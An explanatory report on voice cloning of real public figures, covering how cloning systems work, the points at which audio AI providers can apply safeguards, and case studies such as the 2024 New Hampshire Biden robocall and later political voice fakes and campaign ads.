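# Voice cloning of real public figures: how audio AI providers control it and which safeguards work

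## How voice cloning works and where a provider can intervene

Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. The output is called a voice clone, and the sample of the person's speech used to make it is called the reference recording. For most of speech synthesis's decades-long history, each new voice needed its own large database of recordings, and the result sounded flat or stitched together. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) traces the change to Google's WaveNet, a neural network that generated natural-sounding waveforms in 2016, and to later systems such as VALL-E, which needed only a few seconds of a speaker's audio.

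Companies now sell voice cloning as an ordinary web service. Its users include narrators, dubbing studios and people who have lost the ability to speak. People can also use it to attribute invented words to a public figure, meaning someone whose voice many listeners could recognise or whose words carry public authority. The provider (the company or laboratory that offers the model) has different ways to intervene depending on where in the process it has access to the recording, the text and the sound.

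### From a recording to new speech

Most current systems work in three stages. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the reference recording into numbers. A larger model uses those numbers and the user's text to predict a sequence of audio tokens, which are codes that each represent a fraction of a second of sound. A decoder then converts the tokens into an audio waveform.

In some systems, the encoder outputs a speaker embedding, a single list of usually a few hundred numbers that represents how the voice sounds. Other systems keep the recording as a sequence of tokens. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026), a paper on a multilingual cloning model, distinguishes two ways of using these tokens. In one, the recording and its transcript come before the new text, and the model generates the new speech as a continuation. In the other, the model receives the recording's tokens without a transcript.

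The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of speech models from the Chinese company Alibaba that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The user supplies either a recording alone, which the system reduces to an embedding, or a recording with its transcript, which preserves rhythm and intonation better. For every 80 milliseconds of speech, one version of the model predicts sixteen codes, of which the first carries mainly content and the rest carry acoustic detail. Sound can start about a tenth of a second after the request, which is fast enough for live conversation, but any check on the output must either run while the speech is playing or delay it.

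According to *HeyGen Voice* (HeyGen Research, 2026), most voice cloning systems copy the effects of the microphone and room along with the voice, so a voice cloned from a phone recording still sounds like a phone recording. HeyGen, which makes talking-video software, built its model to separate the speaker's voice from the recording conditions.

### Other ways to make a voice

When a voice is cloned from a short sample, the recording steers the model's output without changing the model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to fit one speaker. According to *Voice cloning*, a guide from ElevenLabs, one of the largest sellers of synthetic speech, fine-tuned clones work better across emotions and speaking styles, where clones from a short sample can become inconsistent.

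Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person talks, and the software keeps the words but replaces the speaker's voice with the target's. Because the user doesn't type a script, a provider that wants to check the words must first transcribe them.

Conversational speech models answer a user aloud in real time. The developer chooses a voice at the start of the session, and the model generates the words during the conversation, so here too there is no script to review beforehand.

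A voice can also come from a text description, such as "a calm adult voice with a mid-range pitch". *TTSonic* (2026) presents a modular speech system in which a small added module generates a speaker embedding from the description. This embedding replaces the one the encoder would have computed from a recording, and the rest of the system stays the same. Screening recordings therefore does not cover voices made from descriptions. Providers can, however, separate these functions. The Qwen Team released distinct models for cloning voices, designing them from descriptions, and using preset voices supplied by the provider.

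Current products ask for very little audio:

| Product | Reference recording |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3 seconds |
| OpenAI custom voices | up to 60 seconds; at least 10 recommended for its conversational model GPT-Live, with 5 seconds of actual speech |
| xAI's *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio* | 2 minutes |
| ElevenLabs, instant clone | 1–2 minutes recommended, 10 seconds minimum |
| ElevenLabs, fine-tuned clone | 30–180 minutes, then usually 3–6 hours of processing |

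These are the lengths of audio that give a good result. They do not protect politicians, because a single published speech or interview is usually longer than all but the last of them.

### Comparing two voices

A provider often needs to know whether two recordings come from the same person. It may want to compare an upload with the recording in which the voice's owner gave consent, or with the known voice of a head of government. Speaker verification does this by computing an embedding for each recording and measuring how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The usual score is the cosine similarity:

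cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the two lists treated as vectors. A score of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The provider picks a threshold, and the software reports a match for every score above it.

Suppose a provider tests its consent check on ten pairs of recordings. Five pairs come from the same speaker and have similarity scores of 0.82, 0.74, 0.68, 0.55 and 0.41. Five come from different speakers and score 0.62, 0.48, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.10. With the threshold at 0.50, the check passes one pair that should fail (0.62), which is a false accept, and fails one that should pass (0.41), which is a false reject. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false accept but results in two false rejects. Lowering it to 0.40 removes the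 false reject but results in two false accepts, and no threshold classifies all ten pairs correctly.

At a threshold of 0.50, both error rates in the example are 20%, and engineers call this shared value the equal error rate. *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting recordings from cloning, sets its threshold where the two rates are equal, but a provider doesn't have to. For a consent check, a provider may set the threshold high to keep out impostors, even though this rejects more honest customers. With a blocked-voice list, which names people whose voices nobody may clone, a match leads to refusal, so a high threshold lets more of the listed voices through.

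Good verification models make few errors under test conditions. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) compared eleven public speech models on recordings and clones of 100 American public figures. The best four had equal error rates below 2%, while another widely available model had 12%. However, in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reject the comparison between a voice and a fingerprint. A person's voice varies with age, mood, health and speaking style, and embeddings also pick up features of the recording conditions. A system that does well on matched test recordings may therefore do much worse on a compressed clip from a rally.

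Long lists also raise the risk of false matches, because each added name is another chance of one. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) reports a test with a roster of roughly 1,100 professional voice actors and clones of people who were not on it. With a general-purpose encoder, 46% of the clones from one cloning system and 54% from another falsely matched at least one actor above the threshold. A different encoder lowered these rates to 18% and 14%. Cloning was only part of the cause, because with the general-purpose encoder even real recordings matched an average of 3.9 wrong actors above the threshold.

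### Whether listeners can tell

Providers cannot rely on listeners to recognize synthetic voices. In the largest recent test, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people playing an online game judged whether clips were real or fake, with fakes from 138 speech systems. They correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. For fakes from commercial services, the figure was 61.3%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a 2021 round of the game, with 13 older systems, players identified 72.9% of the fakes and 72.7% of the real recordings. The main change since then is that people more often mistake real recordings for fakes, which could help politicians disown genuine recordings.

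The players knew they had to judge whether each clip was fake, and the game told them the answer after each round. Someone answering the phone has neither advantage. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, average accuracy was below chance.

Listeners seem to find cloned voices harder to detect than generic AI voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 speakers with ElevenLabs' instant service, using about four minutes of speech from each. British listeners labelled 58% of the clones as human, against 62% of the real recordings, a difference that was not statistically significant. They labelled only 41% of ElevenLabs' generic voices as human. The researchers removed breaths and noise from all the clips, taking away cues that might have helped listeners, but they collected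 the data in October 2024 and the technology has since improved.

Sounding human is different from sounding like a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners a real clip and a clone of the same speaker. The median listener judged them to be the same person in 83% of trials, compared with 11% for two different but similar speakers. Tang and Groh found a lower rate, 59%, but listeners in their study judged two real recordings of the same public figure to be the same person only 69% of the time.

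Both results leave it largely unclear how well voters would judge the voice of a political leader they hear every week. Although the voices in *VIPBench* belonged to celebrities, listeners named the first speaker correctly in only about a fifth of trials, so most of the judgments compare unfamiliar voices. I would not expect a policy that relies on voters' judgment to achieve much.

### Where a provider can act

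A company that runs the model on its own servers can intervene at six points, from when a customer signs up to when somebody asks who made a suspicious clip. The table lists these points and shows what happens to each when users run the model on their own computers.

| Point | What the provider can do | On the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Decide who may clone voices and record who they are | Disappears |
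| Upload | Check consent and compare the recording with a blocked-voice list | Disappears |
| Request | Refuse a script or a voice description | Disappears, except for refusals trained into the model |
| Generation | Limit the model to approved voices and stop speech that departs from them | Disappears if it depends on a separate program |
| Finished file | Add a watermark and provenance metadata | Depends on the user leaving the marking step in place |
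| Later investigation | Match a clip to an account and test whether it is synthetic | Account records disappear; tests on the audio remain |

OpenAI intervenes at several of these points. It limits cloning from recordings to eligible customers, though any API customer can create a voice from a description. It rejects an upload if the speaker doesn't match the consent recording. It also tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character, but because this is only an instruction, its effect depends on what happens when a customer ignores it.

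During generation, a provider can use an output voice classifier, a program that checks whether the speech has departed from the approved voice. This matters most for conversational models, which produce unscripted speech. After generation, the provider can add a watermark, an inaudible signal that a matching detector can find, and attach provenance metadata, which is signed information about how the file was made.

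A provider needs records to investigate misuse. ElevenLabs says it can trace all audio from its models to the responsible user. It also does not let customers export their clones, so every new sentence has to pass through its servers. OpenAI offers some customers the option of not having their data retained. Creating a voice is incompatible with that option, but speech from GPT-Live is eligible for it, so OpenAI could presumably know who made a voice without having a record of what the voice later said.

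None of this applies to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run without the developer's control. The Qwen Team published its cloning models this way. Outsiders then have only the finished audio to examine. If it carries no watermark, they need a passive detector, a program that judges whether audio is synthetic without relying on a watermark. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5% of the time overall, far more often than their listeners. It was right 83.7% of the time on speech from models that predict audio tokens one after another, which they say is the dominant type among open releases. Sun and colleagues add that compression, background noise and re-recording weaken many detectors, and a clip that has passed through a phone line or a messaging app may have undergone all three.

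## The New Hampshire robocall of January 2024

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of the state's voters received an automated phone call in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's told them to stay home on Tuesday. The case is unusually well documented because investigators later obtained the emails, payment records and call logs. Most of the detail below comes from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, fined the man responsible.

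### The commission and the clone

That man was Steve Kramer, a political consultant who said he had worked on campaigns in 38 states. He had a contract with Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, to get Phillips onto the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania. He said the Phillips campaign knew nothing about the call.

Kramer wrote the script himself. At 8:57 on Saturday morning he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician who was familiar with AI tools. The magician made the audio with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

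In Kramer's script, Biden accused Republicans of trying to draw Democrats and independents into the Republican primary. Kramer added "What a bunch of malarkey" because he considered "malarkey" Biden's catchphrase and thought it would get attention. In the script, Biden then told listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." This was false, since voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

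ElevenLabs did not stop the cloning of Biden's voice. For quick clones, it relied on self-attestation, a user's unverified statement that they have the right to clone a voice, and Biden had not given permission. The company had an account holder on record, but that could help only after the fact. It introduced its blocked-voice list only after the robocall.

A filter that looks for a politician's name would have had trouble catching this script. It never mentions Biden, the speaker doesn't introduce himself, and the only politician named is Donald Trump. Most of it reads like ordinary campaign talk, and only the advice to skip a particular election is suspicious.

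### The calls

On Friday, before he had a recording, Kramer had approached Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. He asked for about 25,000 calls, supplied a list of likely Democratic primary voters, and told the company to start at 6:15 p.m. on Sunday and to leave the message on answering machines too.

Kramer also chose the number that would appear on voters' phones. It belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a campaign urging Democrats to write Biden's name on the ballot. Fortune (2024) identified her, though the FCC did not. Kramer found her number in campaign finance filings. He told investigators that he wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one.

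Voice Broadcasting used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. Life passed the calls to telephone carriers, and Lingo Telecom was the first carrier for some of them. American carriers have to sign calls under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which includes a rating of how far the carrier has checked the caller's right to use the displayed number. According to an FCC news release, Lingo gave these calls the highest rating without trying to verify the number. The telephone network therefore had a relevant control in January 2024, but because of Lingo's error, calls showing a false number received the highest rating. Lingo told Fortune that it had complied with all federal regulations and industry standards and had played no part in producing the calls.

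By 7:12 p.m. Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls, roughly 170 a minute if it started on schedule. A safeguard that relied on complaints would have had less than an hour to stop them. Sullivan got her first call at about 6:17, from a man calling back about a "political call" from her number, and she shrugged it off. By about eight o'clock, after the robocalls had ended, she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She got so many partly because Voice Broadcasting, with Kramer's permission, had added a sentence telling people to call her number to opt out of further calls. She reported the matter to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning.

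It is unclear how many voters the voice fooled. One woman told Sullivan that President Biden had called her. The three voters who later sued all realized it was not him, and all voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025).

### How investigators found the tool and the client

A call from a false number can still be traced because carriers keep records of who handed them each call, and an industry group follows those records back from one company to the next. Kramer had told the magician that the false number made their call untraceable. The industry group had answered the FCC's subpoena by January 31. Lingo identified Life as its customer, and Life named Kramer as its client in an answer dated February 7.

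Pindrop, an audio security company, analyzed the recording and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had produced it. Bloomberg reported on January 26, five days after the calls, that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. By then the user no longer needed the account. The phone companies' records led to Kramer, the organizer, but ElevenLabs' records could lead only to its customer, the magician. According to Kramer, the magician did not know how Kramer would use the recording.

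The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer accepted responsibility three days later. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that Kramer has said he wanted to send a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. His conduct at the time doesn't fit this explanation well. On the morning after the calls, he sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh", and the magician said he was told to delete their emails. Kramer then stayed silent for weeks while the press looked for the culprit.

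### Rulings, fines and trials

| Proceeding | Outcome | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on AI voices, February 2024 | Consent rules for robocalls cover AI-generated voices | In force; a request for a political exemption had received no decision by October 28 |
| FCC settlement with Lingo, August 2024 | $1 million penalty and a compliance plan | Settled |
| FCC fine on Kramer, September 2024 | $6 million | Kramer was refusing to pay in December 2025 |
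| Civil claims against three phone companies, spring 2025 | One dismissal and one consent judgment | Closed |
| Criminal trial of Kramer, June 2025 | Acquittal on all 22 counts | Final |
| Civil claims against Kramer, November 2025 | $22,500 in damages and a nationwide injunction | Kramer was refusing to pay in December 2025 |

On February 6, 2024, the FCC ordered the carrier, Lingo, to stop originating unlawful robocalls and told other carriers that they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it failed to comply within 48 hours. Two days later, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice". The consumer group Public Citizen welcomed the ruling in a statement, *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can't Solve the Larger Problem*, but called it insufficient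 to protect elections.

The FCC fined Kramer under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids displaying a false number with intent to defraud or cause harm. The offense was displaying the false number, and the FCC treated the cloned voice as evidence of intent. The agency verified 3,000 of the 9,581 calls, set the fine at $1,000 for each verified call, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. If Kramer had posted the same recording on social media, the FCC could not have fined him under this law.

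He never contested the fine. Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025) reports that he refuses to pay either the FCC or the voters who sued him. Swenson's article from October 2026 mentions the fines and damages but no payment. The government can go to court to collect unpaid fines. The Justice Department won a judgment of nearly $10 million against a man named Rhodes, who had made thousands of calls with false numbers.

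Lingo's penalty was $1 million, half of what the FCC first proposed, but the compliance plan may matter more. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the plan requires Lingo to confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records. Lingo may give the highest rating only to calls from numbers that it supplied to the caller.

New Hampshire's attorney general originally brought 26 criminal charges, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden robocall scam mastermind fined $6 million for New Hampshire plot*. The charges were felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate. The jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 counts it decided, even though he had openly admitted commissioning the calls.

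The civil case ended differently, partly because civil claims need less proof and partly because Kramer never appeared. The League of Women Voters and three voters had sued Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting, but not ElevenLabs or the magician. A *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) ended the claims against Lingo and bars the plaintiffs from bringing them again. Life and Voice Broadcasting both agreed to a *Consent Judgment* (2025).

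Because Kramer did not respond, the court took the allegations against him as true without testing them at a trial. The magistrate judge found him liable on all four counts, under the federal Voting Rights Act, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two New Hampshire election laws. She set damages at $2,500 per voter and tripled them because he had acted knowingly. She also recommended barring him from using automated election calls anywhere in the United States with recordings that attribute statements to a person without that person's consent. The district judge approved all of this in November 2025 in a one-page ruling, *Order* (McAuliffe, 2025). The judgment is a weaker precedent than it looks because the magistrate judge assumed, without deciding, that private parties may sue under the Voting Rights Act, the only federal law involved that isn't about telephones.

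The Club for Growth, a conservative political group, has since challenged the limits that the 2024 ruling placed on AI voices. In August 2026 it asked the FCC to let political callers use artificial voices on calls to mobile phones without prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) opened the request to public comment. *Conservative anti-tax group seeks FCC approval for AI robocalls* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the group's president wants political speech treated like automated calls about package deliveries and bank accounts. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Swenson that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters and a waiver could weaken a major deterrent.

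An FCC spokesperson said in October that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the request, and the docket contained no decision as of October 28, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026). Even a waiver would not have made Kramer's calls lawful, because the laws on false caller ID and voter intimidation would still have applied.

### What would have stopped the call

No control is known to have stopped any of the calls before they reached voters. Self-attestation and the carrier's rating both failed because nobody checked the claim behind each. The call tracing, the identification of ElevenLabs, the account suspension and every legal measure came after the last call.

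Of the safeguards that came later, ElevenLabs' blocked-voice list would have been the most direct obstacle. A sitting president is an obvious entry for such a list, and a match would have stopped the magician before he had any audio to sell. Requiring the voice's owner to record a consent statement should have had the same effect. The magician could still have tried another tool, and he had time to do so because Kramer sent the script about 33 hours before the calls were due to start. But he was an acquaintance of Kramer's working for $150, and he might well have given up.

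A rule against scripts that discourage people from voting could also have worked if it had applied to the meaning of the text. Its advantage is that it would apply regardless of whose voice the customer uploads.

The compliance plan would have made less difference than its strictness suggests. Under the plan, Lingo could no longer give the highest rating to a call from Sullivan's number, because the number came from another carrier, US Cellular. A lower rating doesn't block a call by itself, although call-blocking software can use it as a sign that the call is suspicious. An FCC commissioner was similarly cautious, writing that Lingo could have "limited the consequences" of the scheme.

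Voice Broadcasting was arguably better placed to stop the calls than ElevenLabs or Lingo. It had the client's name, the recording and the number he wanted to show as the caller ID, and its staff added a sentence to the message. Kramer said the company did not know about his plan. A confirmation code sent to the caller ID number would have reached Sullivan's phone on Sunday afternoon, before the calls to voters began.

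New laws would probably have made the least difference to Kramer himself, who displayed a false number to deceive people even though that was already illegal. According to Token Runner, Louisiana now requires AI-generated calls in a public figure's voice to begin with a disclosure that the voice is AI-generated, but a caller who wants voters to believe they are hearing the president has a strong reason to leave it out.

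## Other political voice fakes and what stopped them

In the New Hampshire case, a security company identified the software that had produced Biden's voice, which rarely happens. Published accounts of eight other cases from 2023 to 2026 do not name the cloning tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether a provider's safeguard failed or the provider had none. No provider is known to have stopped any of these fakes. Opposition came mostly from the people imitated, reporters and fact-checkers, after the fakes were public.

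The cases fall into four groups: anonymous recordings meant to deceive the public, private messages in an official's voice, fundraising fraud, and ads that a campaign publishes under its own name, usually with a label. A safeguard that works against one group can be useless against another.

| Case | Format and channel | Tool; provider's safeguard | Who exposed it, and how fast | Removed | Punished |
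|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michal Šimečka, Slovakia, September 2023 | Fake phone call; Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, email | Unidentified; unknown | Šimečka and a newspaper, immediately | No removal reported | Nobody known; a prosecutor decided to investigate |
| Sadiq Khan, London, November 2023 | Fake leaked recording; TikTok, Facebook, X | Unidentified; unknown | Mayor's office and police, within about a day | No removal reported; it resurfaced later | Nobody; police found no crime |
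| Marco Rubio, June 2025 | Voicemails and texts on Signal | Unidentified; unknown | State Department, after about two weeks | Not public | Nobody known |
| Candidates' voices in donation scams, 2026 | Fraudulent appeals to donors | Unidentified; unknown | General FBI warning with no named case | Not stated | Nobody named |
| Jon Ossoff, November 2025 | Opponent's video on X | Unidentified; unknown | Small label; local press the same week | No removal reported | Nobody; the ad was legal |
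| James Talarico, March 2026 | Party committee's online ad | Unidentified; unknown | Faint label; CNN the same week | No removal reported | Nobody known |
| James Talarico, September 2026 | Opponent's online ad | Unidentified; unknown | Press, soon after release | No removal reported | Nobody known |
| Josh Shapiro, October 2026 | Opponent's campaign ad | Unidentified; unknown | The fake Shapiro says the ad is AI | No removal reported | Nobody known |

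### Anonymous recordings aimed at the public

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on September 30, 2023, Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister and one of the country's best-known pro-Kremlin politicians, posted a recording on his Telegram channel. According to the International Press Institute's *Fake voices of Europe*, it appeared to capture Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, telling the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes in Roma villages. The conversation never took place, though Tódová later said that the recording "sounded like my voice".

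Šimečka and Denník N, Tódová's newspaper, immediately denounced the recording, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But the denial had trouble reaching voters. The recording appeared during the 48 hours before the polls opened, when Slovak media and politicians are supposed to stay silent, according to Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023). The manipulated-media rule at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, covered only doctored video, so an audio fake did not break it.

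According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, Meta had reviewed videos with AI-generated voices earlier in the campaign and left them up because they carried a disclaimer and came across as satire. On September 26, in another clip, a fake of Šimečka's voice announced that his party would raise beer prices by 70 to 100 percent. At least two fakes of his voice therefore circulated within three days. A provider that followed Slovak news could have added his voice to a blocked list after the first.

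Whether that would have prevented the second fake depends on how its makers produced it. The International Press Institute presumes that they used an AI system trained on voice samples from the internet. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* describes a cruder fake, pieced together from existing recordings and then edited with AI. The more its makers relied on splicing real speech, the less a cloning service's upload check could have caught.

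The accusation in the recording also spread as text, where audio safeguards such as watermarks and detectors don't help. Robert Barca of AFP told The Dial that over 100,000 people had seen the recording on Facebook and at least another 30,000 on Instagram, and that people also forwarded it in chain emails with a transcript. A Slovak prosecutor later decided to investigate, according to a March 2024 update to Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023).

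Six weeks after the Slovak vote, fake audio of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, spread the day before a large pro-Palestinian march planned for Armistice Day. In the clip, a voice like Khan's asks why Londoners should cancel the march and suggests moving the Remembrance events instead. Full Fact's *No evidence clip of Sadiq Khan supposedly calling for 'Remembrance weekend' to be postponed is genuine* found several accounts sharing it on Facebook and X on November 10. Khan's office called it a fake. The next day, the Metropolitan Police said it had examined the audio and found no criminal offence.

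For the BBC's *Sadiq Khan says fake AI audio of him nearly led to serious disorder*, a reporter spoke to the man whose account first shared the clip. He gave his name only as Henry, denied making the clip and said he had shared it from TikTok. When the reporter pointed out that nobody had shared it before him, he declined to comment. No report of the case traces the audio further back than him.

The police described the clip as "artificial audio", according to the BBC's *Fake audio of Sadiq Khan is not a crime, says Met*, and the security minister asked people not to repost it. Even after both Khan and the police had confirmed that the recording was fake, Full Fact found a shorter version on Facebook and TikTok with captions presenting it as real. One caption urged people to get Khan "out of office in May".

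Both fakes imitate a leaked private conversation. This format suits a forger because listeners expect a secret recording to sound poor and the speaker to deny it, and there is no official version to compare the clip with. The Slovak case is also harder for providers because one of the two voices belonged to a newspaper journalist. A blocked-voice list limited to heads of government and presidential candidates would have missed all three people. Requiring a recorded consent phrase would have protected them equally, because nobody has to predict who needs protection.

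Some damaging recordings do not contain the politician's voice. In October 2026 a 47-second phone call spread on X as supposed proof that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, had been a patient at a mental health center in Ohio. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim* (2026) reports that the center said it had never treated him and that Talarico said he had never been to Ohio. The only speakers are a male caller and a woman who answers for the center. Lead Stories does not say whether either voice is synthetic, but if one were, a list of politicians' voices would not have caught it.

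### Private messages in an official's voice

In mid-June 2025, someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable dated July 3, which the Washington Post reported a few days later, the impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left at least two of them voicemails in an AI-generated imitation of Rubio's voice. Officials told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

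The FBI had already warned in May 2025 about a wider campaign of messages impersonating senior US officials, and it issued an update in December. According to *BPD Community Alert*, a summary from the Boston police, the criminals first build trust with text messages or a cloned voice, then send a link that moves the target to another platform. The link can steal the target's login details, and the criminals can then use the account to approach the target's contacts.

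Most safeguards against public fakes don't help here. Fact-checkers and platform moderators never hear a voicemail on an encrypted app. A rule about election content doesn't cover a request to continue the conversation elsewhere. A watermark helps only if the recipient suspects something and has a detector. The remaining safeguards are controls at the moment of cloning and the recipient's own habits. A secretary of state is an obvious candidate for a blocked-voice list. For recipients, the FBI (2025) advises finding a phone number for the supposed sender independently and calling it before responding, which works however good the clone is.

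Private fakes also take longer to expose. Khan's office could respond to a public clip within about a day, but an official imitated in private learns of it only when a recipient reports it. In the Rubio case, the cable went out about two weeks after the impostor opened the account. Recipients who fall for such a message may never report it, and those who do may prefer to keep it out of the press.

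### Requests for money

On October 15, 2026, less than three weeks before the US midterm elections, the FBI warned in *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* that scammers use AI tools to generate realistic voices, images and written messages that impersonate candidates, campaigns and others. The warning suggests that the FBI takes the practice seriously, but it is very weak evidence of how common the practice is, because it names no candidate whose voice criminals have cloned and gives no figures for victims or losses.

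The four schemes it describes are older than voice cloning. In the first, scammers promise donors a guaranteed return from a pool that supposedly pays out when the candidate wins. In the second, they claim to collect donations for a legitimate political action committee (a group that raises and spends money on elections), but they have no affiliation with it and keep the money. In the third, they sell campaign merchandise that never arrives, and in the fourth, they use fake voter registration pages to collect personal data. A personal appeal in the candidate's cloned voice would presumably make the first two more persuasive.

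Providers have difficulty telling a fundraising scam from a legitimate appeal by its script, because real campaigns ask for donations all the time and a candidate may well want to use an authorized clone of their own voice to do it. The only difference is whether the candidate has agreed, so a filter based on the script would either block legitimate customers or let scammers through.

The FBI advises people to look up the committee's registration and spending with the Federal Election Commission, and to confirm that contact details belong to the organization the caller claims to represent. As with the checks for impersonated officials, these do not require the victim to judge whether the voice is real.

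### Campaign ads with a named sponsor

Unlike the people behind the fakes above, the makers of the 2025 and 2026 ads do not hide. In November 2025 the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, posted a video in which Senator Jon Ossoff appears to say that he just voted to keep the government shut down. The fake Ossoff adds that he wouldn't know whether this hurts farmers because "I've only seen a farm on Instagram". The campaign wrote the words and used AI to imitate his voice, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025). When asked about the video, a spokesman said the campaign would be "at the forefront" of such tactics.

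Reports often call an ad a deepfake without saying whether the voice is fake or only the picture. For a provider of speech models the difference decides whether the ad is its problem. These are the ads for which published descriptions allow a judgment:

| Ad | What the fake politician does | Synthetic voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Collins on Ossoff, November 2025 | Speaks a script written by the campaign | Yes |
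| Loudoun County Republicans on Virginia governor Abigail Spanberger, February 2026 | Says invented lines between clips of a real speech | Very likely |
| National Republican Senatorial Committee on Talarico, March 2026 | Reads his old posts and adds invented remarks | Yes |
| Senate Leadership Fund on Ossoff, September 2026 | Receives beauty treatments | Apparently not |
| Ken Paxton on Talarico, September 2026 | Delivers a monologue he never gave | Very likely |
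| Stacy Garrity on Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, October 2026 | Talks about taxes, abortion and data centers | Very likely |

WSB-TV (2025), a local station, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1264* also report that the Collins ad mimics Ossoff's voice. For the March ad on Talarico, the evidence comes from Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, who called both the face and the voice "very good". In the three cases marked "very likely", reporters describe an AI-generated politician speaking words that the real one never said, but they do not explain how the makers produced the voice, so it could have come from a human impressionist.

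The Senate Leadership Fund's ad shows AI-generated pictures of Ossoff at a salon, but its script, quoted in *Ossoff Holds Virtual Conference as New Makeup Ad Drops* (Buis, 2026), talks about him in the third person. A safeguard on voice cloning therefore probably would not have applied to it. The ad carried no disclosure of AI use, and Ossoff demanded that the fund take it down.

The ads also vary in how closely they follow the politician's own words, and the March ad follows them most closely. Dale's *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate* describes an 85-second video in which the fake Talarico reads from posts the real one wrote in 2013 and 2021. A person familiar with the committee's thinking defended it as a way to visualize "Talarico's real words". But the fake Talarico also comments on the posts with lines such as "oh, this one is so touching",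 and there is no evidence that the real one ever said them. Farid thought even genuine posts have a different effect when the candidate seems to read them aloud.

Paxton's ad goes further by joining fragments of real remarks, some of them reworded, into a sermon. Talarico did once describe himself as "a Christian who hates Christianity", for example, but according to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton's new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), the ad leaves out his explanation that he kept returning to the faith because he found Jesus's teachings more radical than any political philosophy. A voice provider that allowed accurate quotation but banned invention would have to check each sentence against the record, which is much harder than asking whether Talarico had agreed to the use of his voice.

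Labels have not worked well. In the March ad, the words "AI GENERATED" stay in a corner of the screen for almost the whole video, and Farid admitted that he missed them on first viewing. To see the disclaimer on the Collins video, phone viewers had to open the video full screen and then click again to clear a caption that covered the label. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an odder disclosure in an ad from Garrity's campaign, in which the fake Shapiro himself announces that the ad "was created with AI". The same voice then says, still in the first person, that data center companies gave him $5 million in political contributions.

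Written labels are particularly weak for cloned voices because people who listen without watching, or who receive only the audio, don't see them. A spoken disclosure stays with the audio unless an editor cuts it out. A super PAC in Michigan used both kinds in an ad against the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, which shows that sponsors can disclose clearly if they want to.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Dale that campaigns are starting to treat synthetic media as something they can use openly. If she is right, safeguards that reveal who made a clip will do little to deter them. Tracing a clip to an account is pointless when the sponsor's name appears on the ad, and a detector only confirms what is already on the label. State laws vary, and the Collins ad broke none in Georgia.

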